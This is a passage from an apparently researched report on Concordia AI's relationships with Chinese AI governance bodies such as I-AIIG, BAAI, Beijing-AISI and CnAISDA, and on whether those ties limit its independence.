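Tse and Xue Lan also both sat on the steering committee for the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international report whose principles include validating AI systems before deployment, being able to interrupt them and keeping them under human oversight. Yao, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark were on the committee too. The report gives Xue's affiliation as Tsinghua, without mentioning I-AIIG. In a group this large, Tse and Xue may have had little contact, so the report adds only slightly to the evidence of a tie between their organisations.

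Concordia AI's main English-language reports of 2026 are its own work, except possibly the draft on emergency response, which has unnamed collaborators. Concordia AI presented both the new *State of AI Safety in China* and its risk monitoring results as its own.

BAAI did not co-write the best-practices draft, and Beijing-AISI was founded after the draft and the survey came out. Concordia AI may have written with either of them since. A technical paper with many authors would be especially easy to miss, because Concordia AI's staff may again be listed under another affiliation or none.

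The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not one of the four partners, has a stronger record of joint writing with Concordia AI than any of them. Its governance centre co-wrote the 2023 draft, and less than two years later, in 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a finished framework for managing frontier AI risk. Unlike a policy institute such as I-AIIG, the laboratory can also measure the risks that a framework covers, because its researchers build safety tests, including one for cyberattacks and biological and chemical harm. This probably makes it a more useful co-author now that so much of Concordia AI's own work consists of testing models.

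## Do they advise one another or sit in the same official bodies?

There is no public record of anyone at the four partners holding an advisory post at Concordia AI, or of Concordia AI's staff holding posts at the partners. The partners have more formal ties with one another. Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI helped found CnAISDA, a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. People from all four partners have also worked on an AI safety program that Zeng Yi co-leads for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation. Concordia AI is not listed as a member of either the network or the program.

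### Advisory posts

Tse's posts at WAIC, the AI Industry Alliance and the China Association for Science and Technology are outside the four partners. His seat on the steering committee of the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which GovAI also lists, is outside them too. A short profile could leave out a minor university role but would probably include a major one.

Ng's links with Peking University are in the past. Ng previously worked there and, according to Oxford AIGI, earned a master's degree there as a Yenching Scholar. These links probably left Ng with useful contacts.

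It is harder to check who advises Concordia AI, because no list of its outside advisers seems to be public. Xue Lan or Yang Yaodong may well advise it informally, since both have worked with it on events or publications.

Some of the partners give formal roles to outsiders. I-AIIG has an academic committee, and Elmgren and Guest, in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, presume it is advisory. They mention Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Gao Wen as members and nobody from Concordia AI, but they don't list every member. Zeng's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lists five "collaborating fellows" from universities in Europe and South Africa. None is from Concordia AI, though one, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, spoke at its Hong Kong session.

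Concordia AI staff and scholars from the partners have also worked on the same international projects. Zeng was a member of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, and Tse belonged to its wider consultative network. Singer and colleagues record that Zeng sat on the expert advisory panel for the international scientific report that Ng helped write, and that Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser to the report. These are weak links, because both projects involved many people from many countries.

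### CnAISDA

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an article from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, lists eight member institutions. Besides Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI, they are:

- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the industry ministry

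I-AIIG named the same eight as founders in July 2026.

CnAISDA's members do not work together much day to day. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by a newsletter writer who attended several of the summit's side events, describes it as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. In October 2025 it still had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article by Singer, Elmgren and Guest. It uses Tsinghua's address and phone number. Concordia AI therefore misses out on a title and some meetings, but not on a large shared research effort.

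Nobody has explained publicly why Concordia AI is not a member of CnAISDA. Its founders are all universities, state-backed laboratories or government-affiliated think tanks, and Concordia AI is none of these. CnAISDA also claims to represent China in talks with foreign safety institutes, which would be an awkward role for a group that says it has no government affiliation. It is unclear whether Concordia AI ever asked to join.

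Beijing-AISI's absence is more surprising, since its work resembles that of a national safety institute. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* (2024), Elmgren and Guest described Beijing-AISI and a similar Shanghai body as competing for national status. Beijing-AISI hosted Britain's AI Safety Institute for a meeting in October 2024. CnAISDA left out both city bodies, and Singer and colleagues think a network appealed to the government partly because it didn't have to choose a winner.

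Beijing-AISI's leaders are nevertheless involved in CnAISDA as individuals. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* names Wei Kai of CAICT as Beijing-AISI's deputy director, under Zeng. AI Frontiers reports that CnAISDA's website features both, listing Wei under CAICT and Zeng under the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

CnAISDA held its launch event in Paris on 11 February 2025. I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) appeared the next day, and DigiChina had described CnAISDA's website five days before the launch. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research group concerned with extinction risk, wrongly dates CnAISDA's start to June 2025. MIRI probably confused the launch with the June publication of Singer and colleagues' paper on CnAISDA, which it cites in the same passage.

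CnAISDA's Chinese name is older than the organisation. A slide in Zeng's speech at the UN in September 2024 mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of that name. A website with the Chinese name also existed by then, but it did not identify anyone behind it. In early November, experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced a counterpart to the foreign institutes.

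MIRI also includes Zeng in CnAISDA's leadership, but the paper it cites describes him only as one of four notable figures "involved in building" CnAISDA. The same authors later called him one of the "leaders" on CnAISDA's website. However, when DigiChina looked at the site in February 2025, it found no director and ten "experts" with no stated roles. Zeng is best described as one of CnAISDA's experts, who helped build it and has no known office there. He takes part through the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so his involvement does not make Beijing-AISI a member.

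CnAISDA held a closed-door dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure at WAIC on the evening of 18 July 2026, the day before Concordia AI's forum. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) names the co-hosts as I-AIIG, two other Tsinghua bodies and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies. Yao opened the meeting and warned of misuse, loss of control over long tasks and the erosion of people's thinking. Xue spoke on assessing national AI capability, Xu Wei of Tsinghua on safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory on a way to grade how well organisations manage AI safety.

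More than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. I-AIIG did not publish a full list of attendees. It does not mention Concordia AI or Zeng, but it also does not name anyone from Peking University or BAAI, which are founding members. Tse or Ng could easily have been in the audience, since Concordia AI was holding an event at the same conference the next day.

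### Zeng Yi's own networks

Zeng announced the Chinese AI Safety Network in June 2024, a month before he described it at Concordia AI's Shanghai forum. No list of its members seems to be public, so it is unclear whether Concordia AI or any of the other partners belongs to it. Elmgren and Guest doubted that the network was an important centre of safety work in China, partly because its website was only in English. They also noted that it was not closely connected to the government, unlike the foreign safety institutes.

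The World Internet Conference's AI Safety and Governance Program is much better documented. Zeng leads it with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Beijing-AISI co-organises it. In July 2025 the World Internet Conference listed as participants 24 of its member organisations, mostly companies and Chinese state bodies, along with 12 invited experts, including Yang Yaodong, and one observer, the AI developer MiniMax.

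That December Zeng, Wang and colleagues published the program's report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. It proposes a system of AI governance centred on the United Nations. Staff of Beijing-AISI and the Institute of Automation helped write it, and the contributors included people from Tsinghua, BAAI and Peking University.

On 20 March 2026 Zeng chaired a meeting in Beijing to discuss a new report on how countries understand and govern the risks of frontier AI. More than 50 experts took part. Xue attended as an adviser to the World Internet Conference's AI committee, which Zeng co-chairs, according to the conference. Xue is not known to have a similar formal role at Concordia AI. The organisers planned to release the findings at their 2026 summit in Wuzhen.

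| | CnAISDA founders, February 2025 | Program list, July 2025 | Report contributors, December 2025 | Program meeting, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tsinghua** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **BAAI** | Yes | No | Yes | Not named |
| **Peking University** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Beijing-AISI** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Concordia AI** | No | No | No | Not named |

An absence from one of these lists may mean very little. Tsinghua and BAAI were missing from the July 2025 list but contributed to the report five months later. Most organisations on the July list were already members of the World Internet Conference, so Concordia AI may have been absent only because it was not a member.

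Concordia AI's absence from the December list is more informative, because that list included people who had only commented on the report. Tse, Ng and Duan Yawen are not on it under another affiliation either, so Concordia AI probably had no acknowledged part in the report. The list does not show whether Zeng invited Concordia AI to contribute, or how often the two organisations talk.

The partners also have direct ties that do not depend on these lists. Elmgren and Guest reported that a slide at the ceremony announcing Beijing-AISI named Yang as one of the institute's "core research forces". Concordia AI has written with Yang and hosted both Yang and Zeng as speakers, but there is no sign that it has a similar role in Zeng's institute.

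### Do these partners limit Concordia AI's independence?

Nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of Concordia AI's independence. The arguments for and against its independence draw mostly on general knowledge of Chinese institutions.

The case for working with state-linked partners is that they have resources and standing that Concordia AI lacks. The best-documented example is its work with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In 2025 they published a risk framework along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers calls the framework and tests a significant step forward for evaluating AI risks in China. Officials and developers in China would probably take such results less seriously from Concordia AI alone.

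Concordia AI has some access to international meetings in its own right. Tse spoke as its head at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where he called for international red lines in safety testing. State-linked partners therefore matter more to its influence inside China than to its reputation abroad.

The worry is that a group that depends on these partners will avoid embarrassing them. DigiChina points out that all the members of CnAISDA are subject to state supervision. Joint work with such bodies can include official positions. The World Internet Conference report, for instance, criticises export controls on technology and adopts the Chinese government's phrase "a community with a shared future for humankind". Concordia AI might have found it difficult to contribute to the parts on safety without appearing to endorse the rest.

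Concordia AI would still face this pressure without its partners. It has an office in Beijing and wants to advise on Chinese policy, so it has reason to be careful. Elmgren and Guest quote an earlier book on China's political system, according to which government bodies still have "significant direct and indirect influence on business".

Concordia AI's newsletter shows that it can criticise its partners at least mildly. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) came out just after three of these partners had founded CnAISDA and Xue had introduced it in Paris. In that issue, Concordia AI wrote that CnAISDA claimed government backing but that government representatives had not yet endorsed it in public. It also questioned CnAISDA's role within China and its ability to test AI systems. However, foreign researchers were raising the same doubts, and Concordia AI published its criticism in English, so this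 does not show that it could make a more damaging criticism in Chinese.

Tse's public message is more favourable to China. In the *Time* article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse rejected the idea that China does not care about AI safety and that America can therefore ignore it too. Singer, Elmgren and Guest are more sceptical. They find in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA has taken little substantive action and that Chinese policy puts economic growth ahead of safety. The two views are compatible, since China could be doing more than Americans assume and still too little. Political pressure aside, Tse has reason to make this argument because Concordia AI's international work depends on Americans believing that co-operation with China is possible.

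State-linked partners can also make work abroad harder. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers with the organisations it names. According to AI Frontiers, the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but it is likely to discourage it because the limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI. An American laboratory might therefore hesitate to join a technical workshop that Concordia AI held with BAAI.

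The closest thing to a reply from Concordia AI is its 2024 statement that it takes no government money and has no government affiliation. That year Wendell Wallach introduced it as "an independent Beijing-based organization" on *The State of AI Safety in China*, a Carnegie Council podcast he hosted about the report of the same name. Wallach had known Tse for many years and was introducing a guest, so this is not an outside assessment. Concordia AI's own statement doesn't settle the question either, because an organisation can take no government money and still avoid certain subjects to protect its access. Concordia AI's risk ratings could provide better evidence, if it rates models from BAAI or the Shanghai AI Laboratory and publishes the results even when they are poor.
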